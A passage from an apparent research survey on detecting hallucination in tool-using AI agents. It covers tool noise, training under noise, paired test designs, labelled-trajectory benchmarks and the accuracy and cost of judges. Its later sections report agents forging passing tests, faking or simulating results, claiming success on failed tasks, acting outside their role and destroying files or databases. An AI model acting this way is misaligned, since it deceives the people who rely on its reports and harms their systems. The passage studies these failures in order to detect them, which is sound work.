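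The second signal is the probability of each possible next action, either a call to one of the 16 tools or a reply to the user. After an error message, the model became more likely to read the records again in 34 tasks and less likely in two. Xu and colleagues also followed later steps. When an error message changed the model's preferred action, the model switched to a tool that reads the records in 16 of 28 cases. When a false status changed it, the model never switched to a reading tool, and in 9 of 15 cases it switched to an action that alters the company's records.

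A false status can therefore lead an agent to change an order while barely affecting the surprise measure. This is dangerous, but it is not always a hallucination. In eight tasks, nothing earlier in the conversation ruled out the false status, so an agent that acted on it would have had no reason to doubt it.

The signals also can't yet serve as a working detector, because computing them requires comparing each tool return with the true record, which someone monitoring a live agent doesn't have. The study covers one small model and one lookup tool. The researchers replayed a fixed sequence of actions, so the model had no chance to tell a customer anything false.

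### Training agents in noisy environments

Training with noise makes agents more successful under noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing practice tasks. They added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task, and increased the noise once the model did almost as well with it as without.

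In shop tasks from *AgentNoiseBench*, the smaller model's success rate was 24% before training, 32% after training without noise, and 36% after training with noise. Across both models and six kinds of service, adding noise to the same training method raised success rates by 1 to 7 points in noisy tests and by up to 3 points in clean ones. Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered, because when every attempt contained noise, the smaller model did worse on food-delivery tasks than after training with no noise.

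The two projects share several researchers and use similar kinds of noise, so the gains may be smaller with unfamiliar faults. The gains are also in task success, and an agent can fail a task seriously without any false belief or claim. In one case, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and never processed the return. The noise-trained model processed it. In 78% of the 23 shop tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model failed in this way, collecting the right information but not taking the final action.

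Some changes in behaviour could even make the model less honest. The noise-trained model made 11.4 tool calls per noisy task instead of 13.9, and its messages were about twice as long. Chen and colleagues interpret this as more efficient and clearer communication. The model could also be checking less and making more unsupported statements, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the success rate.

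Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on noisy requests and tool descriptions but not on failed calls. It failed 702 times after tool errors, compared with 808 for the same model trained on clean data. Among these failures, replies without a tool call fell from 380 to about 240, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The model had become more persistent, which helps it complete tasks but may not help it avoid hallucination.

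### Why success rates do not measure hallucination

Suppose two agents each handle 100 delivery requests that end in a timeout, and 60 of the changes went through, as in the earlier example. A request counts as a success if the customer gets a correct confirmation.

| After the timeout | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order and confirms the change | 60 | 0 |
| Looks up the order and reports that the change failed | 40 | 0 |
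| Confirms the change without checking | 0 | 100 |
| Successes | 60 | 60 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 100 |
| False claims | 0 | 40 |

Both agents succeed 60% of the time. Agent A should have retried the failed requests, but it never misled anyone. To tell the agents apart, an evaluator has to record whether each one noticed the problem, checked, abstained or asserted something it didn't know.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the situation as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool reported an error, and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a false value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where none existed, so the 58.8% partly reflects false alarms. Telling the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between reported errors and false values.

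In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents mostly admitted failure when a tool returned an outright refusal, but fabricated in up to 38% of cases when it returned partial data.

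Wang and colleagues found that execution failures reduced success more than any other kind of tool noise. If the fabrication results hold more widely, execution failures may still cause relatively little hallucination, because the agent can detect that something is wrong. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different tasks and models, but it is a good reason not to rank kinds of noise by how much they reduce success when the concern is hallucination.

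An agent that notices a problem may still fail to act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which agents used a wrong tool output in their answers even though they had noted the conflict in their reasoning. An evaluator who only looked for signs of doubt in that reasoning would have counted these runs as successes.

### A paired test for hallucination under noise

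A better experiment would start from a saved context, as *MIRAGE-Bench* does, but let the agent carry on to the end. For the delivery company, it could work like this:

1. Stop the run just before the rescheduling tool responds, and prepare several responses. Keep the prompt, the tools and the step limit the same, as *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) does, so that only the response differs.
2. Corrupt a single response and leave later lookups accurate. *When Tools Lie* (2026) limits corruption to one tool call per trial for this reason, which gives an agent that checks a chance to discover the error.
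3. Run each version several times, because agents vary even without noise. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time.
4. Record whether the agent noticed, checked, abstained or asserted, and split its later messages into separate claims.
5. Compare each claim with everything the agent had seen when it made the claim. Compare it with the company's records separately.

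Judged on what the agent had seen, the messages in (a) and (d) are still hallucinations and the one in (b) is still not. A false "success" is harder to judge when it follows an earlier output indicating that Friday was full. The agent then has conflicting evidence, and it hallucinates if it confirms Friday without mentioning the conflict. Evaluators need a rule for such cases, as they did for the questions in *HalluWorld*. *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a reasonable one. An agent abstains if it warns the user that its sources disagree and holds off on the disputed action, but not if it silently picks one source and proceeds. It also abstains if, after a tool failure, it clearly labels the parts of its answer that it could not verify.

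The runs with a true confirmation are the baseline, because agents sometimes make unsupported claims or report imaginary problems even without noise. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes this comparison for wrong answers, using 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one corrupted run. For hallucination, the main result would be the share of corrupted runs with an unsupported claim minus the share of clean runs with one.

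For example, out of 100 pairs, 4 might contain an unsupported claim in both runs, 20 only in the corrupted run and 2 only in the clean run. Unsupported claims then appear in 24% of corrupted runs and 6% of clean runs, so the corruption adds 18 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard check, uses only the 22 pairs in which the two runs differ. If the corruption had no effect, those pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split of 20 to 2 would be very unlikely.

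If researchers corrupt a tool during a live run instead of at a saved point, some agents will never call it. Counting those runs could make an agent appear to resist false information it never saw. *When Tools Lie* excludes 27 such trials, and *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) calculates rates of behaviour only from runs in which the agent received the corrupted output.

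## Benchmarks of labelled trajectories

Before a detector can be scored on an agent's claims, someone has to decide which of them the agent's evidence supports. Researchers have built sets of labelled runs in three ways. For *AgentHallu*, annotators started from wrong answers and traced each one back to the step that caused it. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in existing runs and recorded their locations. For *Beyond Final Answers*, reviewers read runs from an industrial system and marked the types of hallucination they found. The method affects how hard the test is, which errors it contains and how much of a low score is due to the detector.

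### Tracing a wrong answer back to a step

Liu and colleagues collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, and 443 of them ended in a wrong answer. The runs average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43. A thought experiment defines the step that a judge has to find. Let *y* be the answer the agent gave, *y*\* the correct answer, and *y*(*t*) the answer it would have reached if someone had replaced step *t* with its correct version and let the run continue from there. The set of hallucinated steps is

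*H* = { *t* : *y* ≠ *y*\* and *y*(*t*) = *y*\* },

and the responsible step is the earliest one in *H*.

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to send three parcels at £6 each:

1. The agent looks up the price and misreads it as £9.
2. It multiplies £9 by three and gets £27.
3. It tells the customer £27.

If someone corrects step 1, the rest of the run gives the correct answer, £18. Rewriting step 2 or 3 to give £18 would also fix the answer, but step 1 is the responsible step because it comes first.

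The formula is less clear when a run contains two separate errors. Suppose the agent also counts four parcels in step 2 and arrives at £36. Correcting the price alone gives £24, and correcting the count alone gives £27. If the "correct version" of a step means the best step given what came before, no single correction produces the true total, so *H* is empty even though the agent made two mistakes. If it means a step that states the true total, step 2 alone is responsible, despite the earlier misreading.

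The annotators judged what would have happened after a correction, and their protocol does not include rerunning the agent. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) proposes rerunning it. The method edits the suspect content, lets the agent resume from that step, and accepts a candidate set as the root cause only if the answer changes from wrong to right. Since a set can contain more than one error, the method could also handle the case with two errors. But agents vary from run to run, so the test needs several reruns with the edit and several without it.

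### How annotators and judges shaped *AgentHallu*

Finding the responsible step often takes expert knowledge, so Liu and colleagues used language models to help their ten annotators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote worked solutions based on the correct answers, and language models used these solutions to suggest a responsible step. The annotators then checked whether that step introduced the error or passed on an earlier one.

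Before any discussion, the annotators agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, as expected when they only had to compare two answers. They agreed on the category of error in 81.9% of cases. They agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9%, even though they had seen suggestions from a model. They then discussed their disagreements until everyone accepted the label, so 77.9% is not an upper limit on a judge's accuracy.

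The choice of runs matters even more. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers had four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) judge every run, then removed the runs on which all four agreed. This probably removed many easy runs, but it also removed any run that fooled all four models in the same way. The same four models were later among the 13 evaluated on the benchmark.

This lowers the scores, because when four judges disagree about a run, at least one of them must be wrong. If the four gave the same answers again in the evaluation, they could not average more than 75% for getting both the verdict and the step right. This limit doesn't apply to models that weren't used in the filter. The paper doesn't give the number of runs removed, so readers can't convert the published scores into scores on ordinary runs. The difference could be large. If the filter removed as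 many hallucinated runs as it kept, and a judge located the error in every removed one, a published score of 41% would correspond to about 71% without the filter.

Liu and colleagues also report that three models scored about 18 F1 points lower on *AgentHallu* than on three datasets of single answers. They attribute this to the length of the runs and the variety of errors. The filter probably explains part of the gap too.

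### What the judges found in *AgentHallu*

Each model received the question and the full run, and had to decide whether the run was hallucinated and, if so, name the responsible step. Localization accuracy is the share of all 443 hallucinated runs for which the model named the right step, so a hallucinated run that it called clean counts as a failure. The table shows results for the five proprietary models and a random guess.

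| Model | Detection accuracy | Localization, all | Reasoning | User messages | Retrieval | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 41.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 25.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.7% | 36.3% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 20.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.5% | 35.0% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 28.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 33.4% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 30.5% | 26.9% | 19.4% |
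| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 32.7% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 26.8% | 31.3% | 4.9% |
| Random guess | 49.5% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 7.2% |

A judge that flagged every run would be right 64% of the time, because 64% of the runs contain hallucinations. The best model's detection accuracy is less than 7 points higher. Localization accuracy is well above chance for these five models, but the eight open-weight models averaged only 10.9%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

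Tool use is by far the hardest category. The 11.6% in the paper's abstract is the average of the five proprietary models. Disputed labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because the annotators agreed on the step more often in tool-use tasks (85.4%) than in any other kind. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble tracking the environment's state. Many of these errors also leave no false statement to find. In 32 of the 103 cases the agent left out a call it needed, and in 23 it made an unnecessary one, so the judge has to work out what a better agent would have done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did notably better when calls conflicted because the agent had made them at the same time, which leaves a visible contradiction in the trajectory.

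GPT-5's localization accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Part of this drop is expected because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A guesser that flags half of all runs and picks a step at random would be right 10% to 17% of the time on runs of three to five steps, and less than 5% of the time on runs of 11 or more. Relative to chance, GPT-5 did no worse on long runs, but it still got the wrong step about three times out of four.

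Showing the judge one step at a time helped more than anything else the researchers tried. After each step, the judge decides whether the run already contains a hallucination, and stops at the first one it finds. GPT-5's localization accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, above the 41.1% reported as the paper's best result, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 19.0% to 35.9%. Detection barely changed. The method suits a benchmark where the task is to find the earliest error, because the judge can't pick a later step, where the damage becomes obvious, before it has been shown that step. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering raised its localization accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.5%, but raised its detection F1 from 51.8% to 58.6%.

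A random guess is also an easy baseline to beat for localization. If most responsible steps come near the start of a run, a rule that always names step 1 could score well without using the run's contents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each method with three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, and scores the method by how far its accuracy exceeds that of the best rule. Calculating the rules' accuracy requires only the labelled step numbers, so anyone could do the same for *AgentHallu*, whose results table includes only the random guess as a baseline.

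### Errors planted in existing runs

Qiu and colleagues avoided the search for a responsible step by creating it themselves. They took agent runs from five public datasets, had a language model rewrite one step, and then had it adjust the later steps so that the run still made sense. The altered step contains one of three kinds of hallucination:

- In a planning hallucination, the agent makes up a premise and acts on it.
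- In a tool-use hallucination, it invents a tool or an argument, or passes inputs that do not fit the task.
- In a perception hallucination, it calls the right tool but misreports the result. In one example, a database returns the ID number 5 and the agent reports 8.

Three large models from different companies wrote the errors. All three then rated each altered run, and the researchers kept it only if every rating was high enough. The test set is balanced between altered and unaltered runs, and never contains both versions of the same run. The table shows results for six of the 14 models tested. Root-step accuracy is the share of correctly flagged runs in which the model also named the altered step.

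| Model | English: accuracy | English: root step | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: root step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 73.3% | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.2% | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 70.4% | 45.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.6% | 46.1% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 71.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

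Half credit for answering "uncertain" raised these accuracies by at most about one percentage point, because no model gave that answer in more than 2.2% of the agent runs.

Root-step accuracy can't be compared with localization accuracy in *AgentHallu*, because root-step accuracy leaves out the runs that the model missed. Even a poor detector can score well on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the best root-step accuracy in Chinese, although it did worse than chance at judging whether a run was faulty.

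Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45% and 55% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one other model scored exactly 50%, which suggests that they flagged every run. The Chinese scores may have little to do with language, because the Chinese and English runs come from different sources and the Chinese alterations were less reliable. When the researchers checked 100 samples from each set by hand, they found 92% of the English alterations valid but only 84% of the Chinese ones.

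Planting an error in a run doesn't guarantee a correct label. If invalid alterations leave runs with no real error, a perfect judge would call those runs clean, be marked wrong, and score about 96% in English and 92% in Chinese. One example that Qiu and colleagues label as subtle may contain no real error. An agent has to identify a film with an Australian actor. In the altered version, it decides to check Australian productions first because local actors often appear in them, and then searches for the actor's films. This may be a poor strategy, but it is hard to find a claim that the agent's evidence contradicts.

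Qiu and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples from each of three parts of their data. The models improved on test runs with the same kinds of planted error. But they got worse on *AgentHallu*, where the errors are the agents' own, probably because training had taught them what the planted errors look like. The team describe the effects of reasoning only for factual texts, where it helped models find and correct errors but made them less likely to answer "uncertain" about people and things that did not exist.

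### Labels by type in an industrial system

*Beyond Final Answers* covers 225 runs by agents that monitor and maintain industrial equipment. Separate agents fetch sensor data, identify possible faults, make forecasts and write work orders, and another agent summarises the results. In one run, the user asked whether the water flow in a chiller had shown any anomalies during a certain week. The anomaly detection tool returned no output. The summarising agent then reported that it had detected anomalies.

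For each run, a reviewer recorded whether it contained hallucinations, and if so, which types and where. Reviewers found at least one hallucination in 68% of the runs, and nearly half of those runs contained more than one type.

| Type | What the agent does | Share of labels | Agreement between judge and reviewer (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skips or invents a required step, or claims a step that never happened | 38.5% | 0.61 |
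| Factual | Makes a claim that the data contradict | 26.3% | 0.60 |
| Scope | Acts outside its assigned role | 19.8% | 0.66 |
| Logical | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Referential | Refers to an earlier result or object that does not exist | 6.9% | 0.18 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over whole runs, kappa was 0.456. This figure compares a language model with a person, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree, although the paper also calls it agreement between annotators.

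Under the reviewers' rules, a failure counts as hallucination only if there is clear evidence that the agent made something up. Repeating a step does not count, and neither does correcting one's own mistake. The judge's instructions also exclude choosing a poor but available tool, reporting a limitation, and failing because data are missing. An agent that reported the chiller tool's empty result would therefore not have hallucinated. However, the judge sometimes broke these rules by labelling a run as a factual hallucination when the agent was only passing on an error message.

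The study is less consistent in separating hallucinations from other errors. It counts faulty logic as one of its five types of hallucination, so logic errors aren't a separate category. Procedural hallucination, the largest type, includes skipping a required step, which an agent can do without making anything up. Reviewers also marked 11 hallucinations as occurring in observations, which come from the tools, not the agent.

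The paper's definitions vary. In the formal scheme, a scope hallucination is an agent acting outside its role, but the judge's instructions describe it as answering a different question or changing the target of the task. If the reviewers used the formal definition, some of their disagreements with the judge would come from this difference in wording.

The judge flagged 141 of the 153 runs that reviewers had marked as hallucinated, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 clean ones. Its F1 was 0.855, compared with 0.812 for flagging every run. Its instructions included the expected answer, which a monitor of a working system wouldn't have. When the judge and reviewers both flagged a run, they named exactly the same types of hallucination in only 58% of cases.

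Three trained classifiers did worse, with F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.59. One read single steps, one compared each step with the steps before it, and one read the full run. With only 225 labelled runs, they had little training data. The comparison may also be unfair, because their test data probably had a different share of hallucinated cases. All three ranked hallucinated cases above clean ones more often than chance, but their precision was only 47% to 55%. On a set where 68% of cases are hallucinated, a better-than-chance detector should usually have precision above 68%.

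The best predictor was a flag for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and well justified. It had an AUC of 0.908, and 94% of runs without the flag contained hallucinations, compared with 9% of runs with it. The study recommends using such flags in monitors that could stop an agent while it works. But the benchmark software produces them when it evaluates the run, after the run has ended. Some flags also overlap with the hallucination labels. One records whether the agent completed the task, and falsely claiming to have completed it counts as a procedural hallucination. The result shows that two assessments of the same finished run tend to agree, which is a weaker finding than if the flags had predicted hallucinations in advance.

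### Planted errors against natural ones

The three benchmarks have rather similar best accuracies for detection, but these mean different things once we compare them with flagging every run.

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | How runs were selected | Best accuracy | Accuracy of flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHallu* | The agents' own | Only runs on which four judges disagreed | 70.6% | 63.9% |
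| Qiu and colleagues, English | Planted | Only alterations that three models rated highly | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | The agents' own | No filter by judges | 78.6% (the judge sees the expected answer) | 68.3% |

The gain over flagging everything is about 22 points for planted errors, compared with 7 and 10 points for natural ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmarks also differ in their filters, models and definitions, and a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement.

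Evidence from single answers supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on two datasets with the same types of factual error. In one dataset, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty answer. In the other, people had marked errors that models made on their own. All six judges had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of faulty and clean answers judged correctly) on the inserted errors, by 7 to 14 points for statements that contradict known facts and by 17 to 33 points for invented ones. Because balanced accuracy gives faulty and clean answers equal weight, the number of faulty answers in each dataset doesn't explain the gap, but differences in subject matter or labelling could.

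The way researchers plant an error can affect how easily a judge detects it. In a set of documents with planted contradictions, one judge found 91% of those made by adding a sentence but 32% of those made by replacing one. An added sentence leaves the statement it contradicts in place, while a replacement may remove the clearest evidence of the error.

Planted and natural errors can also lead to different conclusions about which errors are hard to find. Tool use was by far the hardest category in *AgentHallu*. In Qiu and colleagues' data, models detected on average 82% of planted tool-use errors, compared with 84% of perception errors and 73% of planning errors. A planted tool-use error is often a wrong value, which a judge can check against the request. A missing tool call is harder to notice, and also harder to plant by rewriting a step.

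Qiu and colleagues argue that their benchmark can substitute for natural hallucinations because models' scores on the two are strongly correlated. For agents, the correlation across the 14 models between scores on the benchmark's English runs and on *AgentHallu* is 0.87 for recall but only 0.17 for accuracy, which is not statistically significant. The recall figure may simply mean that models that flag many runs in one benchmark also do so in the other. The accuracy figure isn't conclusive either, because most of the models had similar accuracy on the planted errors. Still, ranking first on planted errors isn't a good enough reason to choose a judge for real runs.

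Planted errors are still useful for some tests because researchers can make thousands of them, control how subtle they are, and compare each altered run with its original. These tests can show that a detector misses a certain kind of mistake. Researchers need natural runs to find out which mistakes agents make and whether a detector catches them. Natural runs also go out of date. Most of the agents in *AgentHallu* ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and newer models may fail in other ways.

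### What a judge costs

Reviewers of the industrial runs spent 8 to 12 minutes on each, which at an illustrative $30 an hour is $4 to $6 per run. Liu, Xue and colleagues paid far less for model judgments. They spent $30.80 to have gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, judge 9,852 items, or about 0.3 cents each. They also tested five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. These cost between 0.002 and 0.03 cents per item and answered in about a quarter to half a second, compared with two seconds for gpt-6-sol.

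The items were single answers, documents and short chains of reasoning, which contain less text than agent runs. In *AgentHallu*, GPT-5 read about 7,400 tokens per run when it judged the whole run at once and about 25,500 when it judged step by step. At gpt-6-sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, that input would cost about 1.5 cents and 5 cents per run. Step-by-step judging becomes expensive on long runs because the judge rereads all the earlier steps each time it judges a new one. With steps of the same average length, a 200-step run would cost about 40 cents to judge at once and up to $39 to judge step by step. The $39 assumes that the judge doesn't stop early and the provider doesn't charge less for repeated text.

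Cheap judges are sometimes as accurate as more expensive ones. The cheapest decision model matched gpt-6-sol at 83% balanced accuracy when judging whether an answer was consistent with its source text, a task close to checking an agent's message against its tool outputs. It was about 4 points behind on detecting contradictions within a text and 8 points behind on judging whether an answer followed its instructions. On the source-text task, the two models were equally accurate but made opposite errors. The decision model missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

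Reviewing false alarms can cost much more than running the judge. Suppose the cheapest model checked every step of 1,000 clean 30-step runs, with the same false-alarm rate of 3.2% and independent errors. The 30,000 checks would cost less than a dollar, but they would flag about 620 of the runs. At ten minutes per run, people would need more than 100 hours to review them.

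## Finding the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps

The runs in *AgentHallu* average fewer than eight steps, so a judge's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on a coding agent's 100-step run. In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues published step-by-step labels for 2,518 much longer runs: 1,851 of terminal work, 565 of software repair and 102 of bioinformatics analysis. They used the labeled runs to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs that tests whether a judge can find the first mistake, and to train Scout, a small verifier.

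The preprint is unfinished, and some of its counts conflict. For example, the researchers say they selected TRAVERSE's 600 software runs from a collection that has only 565.

### The first-mistake rule

A step is a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits itself to something. Editing a file or settling on a diagnosis counts, but opening a file to read it does not.
- The thought or action is wrong on the evidence available at that point.
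- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

The first mistake is the earliest such step. Annotators never judge the observation, because it comes from the environment.

In the delivery example, the messages in (a) and (c) are mistakes, and the one in (b) is not, because the agent had good evidence for it. The message in (d) meets the first two conditions but not the third, since the delivery had moved and the customer got the right day. The annotators therefore ignore hindsight when judging the evidence but need it to judge what a step leads to. The rule leaves out unsupported claims that happen to be true, though these count as hallucinations on the information-state view.

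Taken literally, the third condition would also make recovery impossible. Rahman and colleagues must mean it more loosely, because they say a later step can offset a mistake.

Two annotators independently labeled each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. A third annotator settled disagreements where possible, and the team discarded the few runs that remained in dispute.

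In 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive error, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. When a run does contain a clear first mistake, identifying it is useful, but it isn't always the sole cause of the failure or the only place to fix the run. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging systems of several agents, tests explanations of a failure by editing a message or plan and running the system again. In its tests, several different edits could each repair the same failed task.

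### Recovery and detection by the agent

The figures that Rahman and colleagues report imply the following counts.

| | First mistake found | No first mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, which the researchers call recovery. About 30% of all solved runs contained a mistake. A perfect detector of mistakes would therefore flag many successful runs, and it would leave 588 failed runs unflagged.

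Rahman and colleagues used a language model to read the reasoning that followed each mistake and judge whether the agent had noticed it. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged going wrong. They call this figure a lower bound, but it could also be too high, because an agent can notice a problem without writing it down. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

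Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. This is probably because software projects come with tests, which expose errors even when the agent doesn't suspect any and confirm when a fix works.

Noticing a mistake seemed to make little difference to recovery in either kind of work. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. The researchers treat these comparisons as tentative because the samples are fairly small. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that alerting an agent to a mistake would be enough for it to recover. The agent may also need to know what is wrong and have a way to check the repair.

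Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover from a mistake, doesn't notice it, and carries on regardless. Each part is common, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs with a first mistake. If they were independent, the figure would be about 19%. The signature combines problems that mostly affect different kinds of agent.

They also found that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs end on a step that looks correct. Part of this follows from the labels, because if the annotators found no mistake in a run, its last step is correct by definition. Without those runs, the share is roughly 41% for software and 78% for terminal work. A monitor that inspected only the last step would still miss many failures, but the problem is much smaller for software than it appears from the 84% figure.

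### Why errors follow errors

In software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These figures are the basis for the claim that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

The ratio alone doesn't show that the first error caused the second. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, and 10 are hard, with a 50% chance. Within each run the steps are independent, so no error ever causes another. Now pick one step from each run and look at the step after it:

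1. On average, 5.9 of the chosen steps are wrong: 0.9 in easy runs and 5 in hard ones.
2. The next step is wrong after about 2.5 of those 5.9, or 43%.
3. The other 94.1 chosen steps are correct, and the next step is wrong after about 3.4 of them, or 3.6%.

An error is about 12 times more likely after another error, simply because a wrong step is a sign that the run is hard. A hard stretch in an otherwise easy run would have the same effect.

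Some evidence suggests that early errors cause later ones. A language model judged whether each mistake was new or the result of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. But this evidence relies on the model's judgment of cause and effect, and two such models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64).

A better test would be to rerun the agent from the first mistake with and without a correction, as *Tracing the Cascade* proposes for finding root causes. Both sets of runs would start at the same point in the same task, so a difference in later errors would be due to the mistake.

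### How many of the mistakes are hallucinations

Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the 6,967 labelled mistakes into 88 types that the researchers had defined in advance, 78 of which occurred. Four of those 78 are clearly hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the agent's evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

| Type | What the agent does | Family it belongs to | Family's share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
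| Hallucinated facts | Invents a file, function, option or fact | Reasoning | 10.8% |
| Hallucinated state | Believes in a result that the observation does not support | Perception | 1.5% |
| False memory of a step | Recalls something that never happened | Memory | 1.2% |
| Unsupported claim | States a conclusion that the data do not support | Output | 0.9% |

The four families make up 14.4% of all mistakes. The four types must make up less than that, because the families also include other errors, such as circular reasoning and answers in the wrong format.

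Other types include some hallucinations. An agent may assume that a program is installed without checking, declare the work finished when it isn't, or misjudge whether a test passed. Adding the families that contain these types raises the upper limit to 26.6%. Attempts to use commands that don't exist could count too, but they belong to the faulty actions family, which also covers typing errors and repeated commands. That family is the largest, at 45.1% of mistakes, so including it would make the limit too high to be useful.

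Exact shares for each type wouldn't solve the problem either. When a second model sorted the same mistakes, the two sets of labels agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the type (kappa 0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions about single types. Overlap between types may be one reason for the disagreement. Gemini never used the type that covers believing in a success that never happened, as in (a), and may have put such cases under "hallucinated state".

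Hallucinations may start a larger share of failures than their share of mistakes suggests, because one mistake can lead to several others. Failed terminal runs in the training data contain 7.5 wrong steps on average. If an agent invents a file and then issues six commands that depend on it, the hallucination is one of seven mistakes but caused the other six. Gemini classed 69% of reasoning mistakes as new errors, compared with 35% of faulty actions. About nine in ten of the mistakes come from terminal runs, so the shares mainly describe that kind of work.

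The scores on TRAVERSE therefore measure how well a judge finds mistakes in general. A judge could be much better or worse at finding hallucinations than at finding other mistakes, and the published results don't separate the two.

### Fabricated results in runs scored as solved

In one run that passed its final check, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Other agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing test. Rahman and colleagues saw this most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. An agent that fakes a result may be exploiting the scoring rather than confused about what it did, but either way, if it claims to have computed the result, that claim contradicts the trajectory.

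The researchers don't report how many runs contained fabricated results. They noticed the pattern while examining a group of only 48 mistakes that fitted none of the 88 types. However, the labels probably miss some cases. A fabricated result that passes the final check hasn't led the run away from what the benchmark counts as a solution, so the third condition of the rule may exclude it.

A separate audit of unsafe actions found the same weakness. One judge identified 65 such actions, mostly destroying files, data or databases, and 54% of them occurred at steps the annotators had labelled correct. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of them. The audit's results also varied with the judge, as one found 3 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action and another found 14.

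An agent's statement that it has finished the work, or even that it has tested it, is poor evidence that the work is right. Turing, a company that supplies human annotators, examined trials on Terminal-Bench 3. Agents claimed success in 84.3% of the trials they failed and 80.6% of those they passed. They had run some kind of check in about 77% of the failed trials and 76% of the successful ones. Turing has a commercial interest in showing that agents need outside evaluation, but its finding is consistent with the fabricated results.

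### How judges did on TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues gave six large models the task, the full run and the definition of an error. Each model had to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table's percentages of clean runs flagged are calculated from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judge | Software: right step | Terminal: right step | Software: failed / clean runs flagged | Terminal: failed / clean runs flagged |
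|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% / 48% | 97% / 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% / 55% | 98% / 79% |
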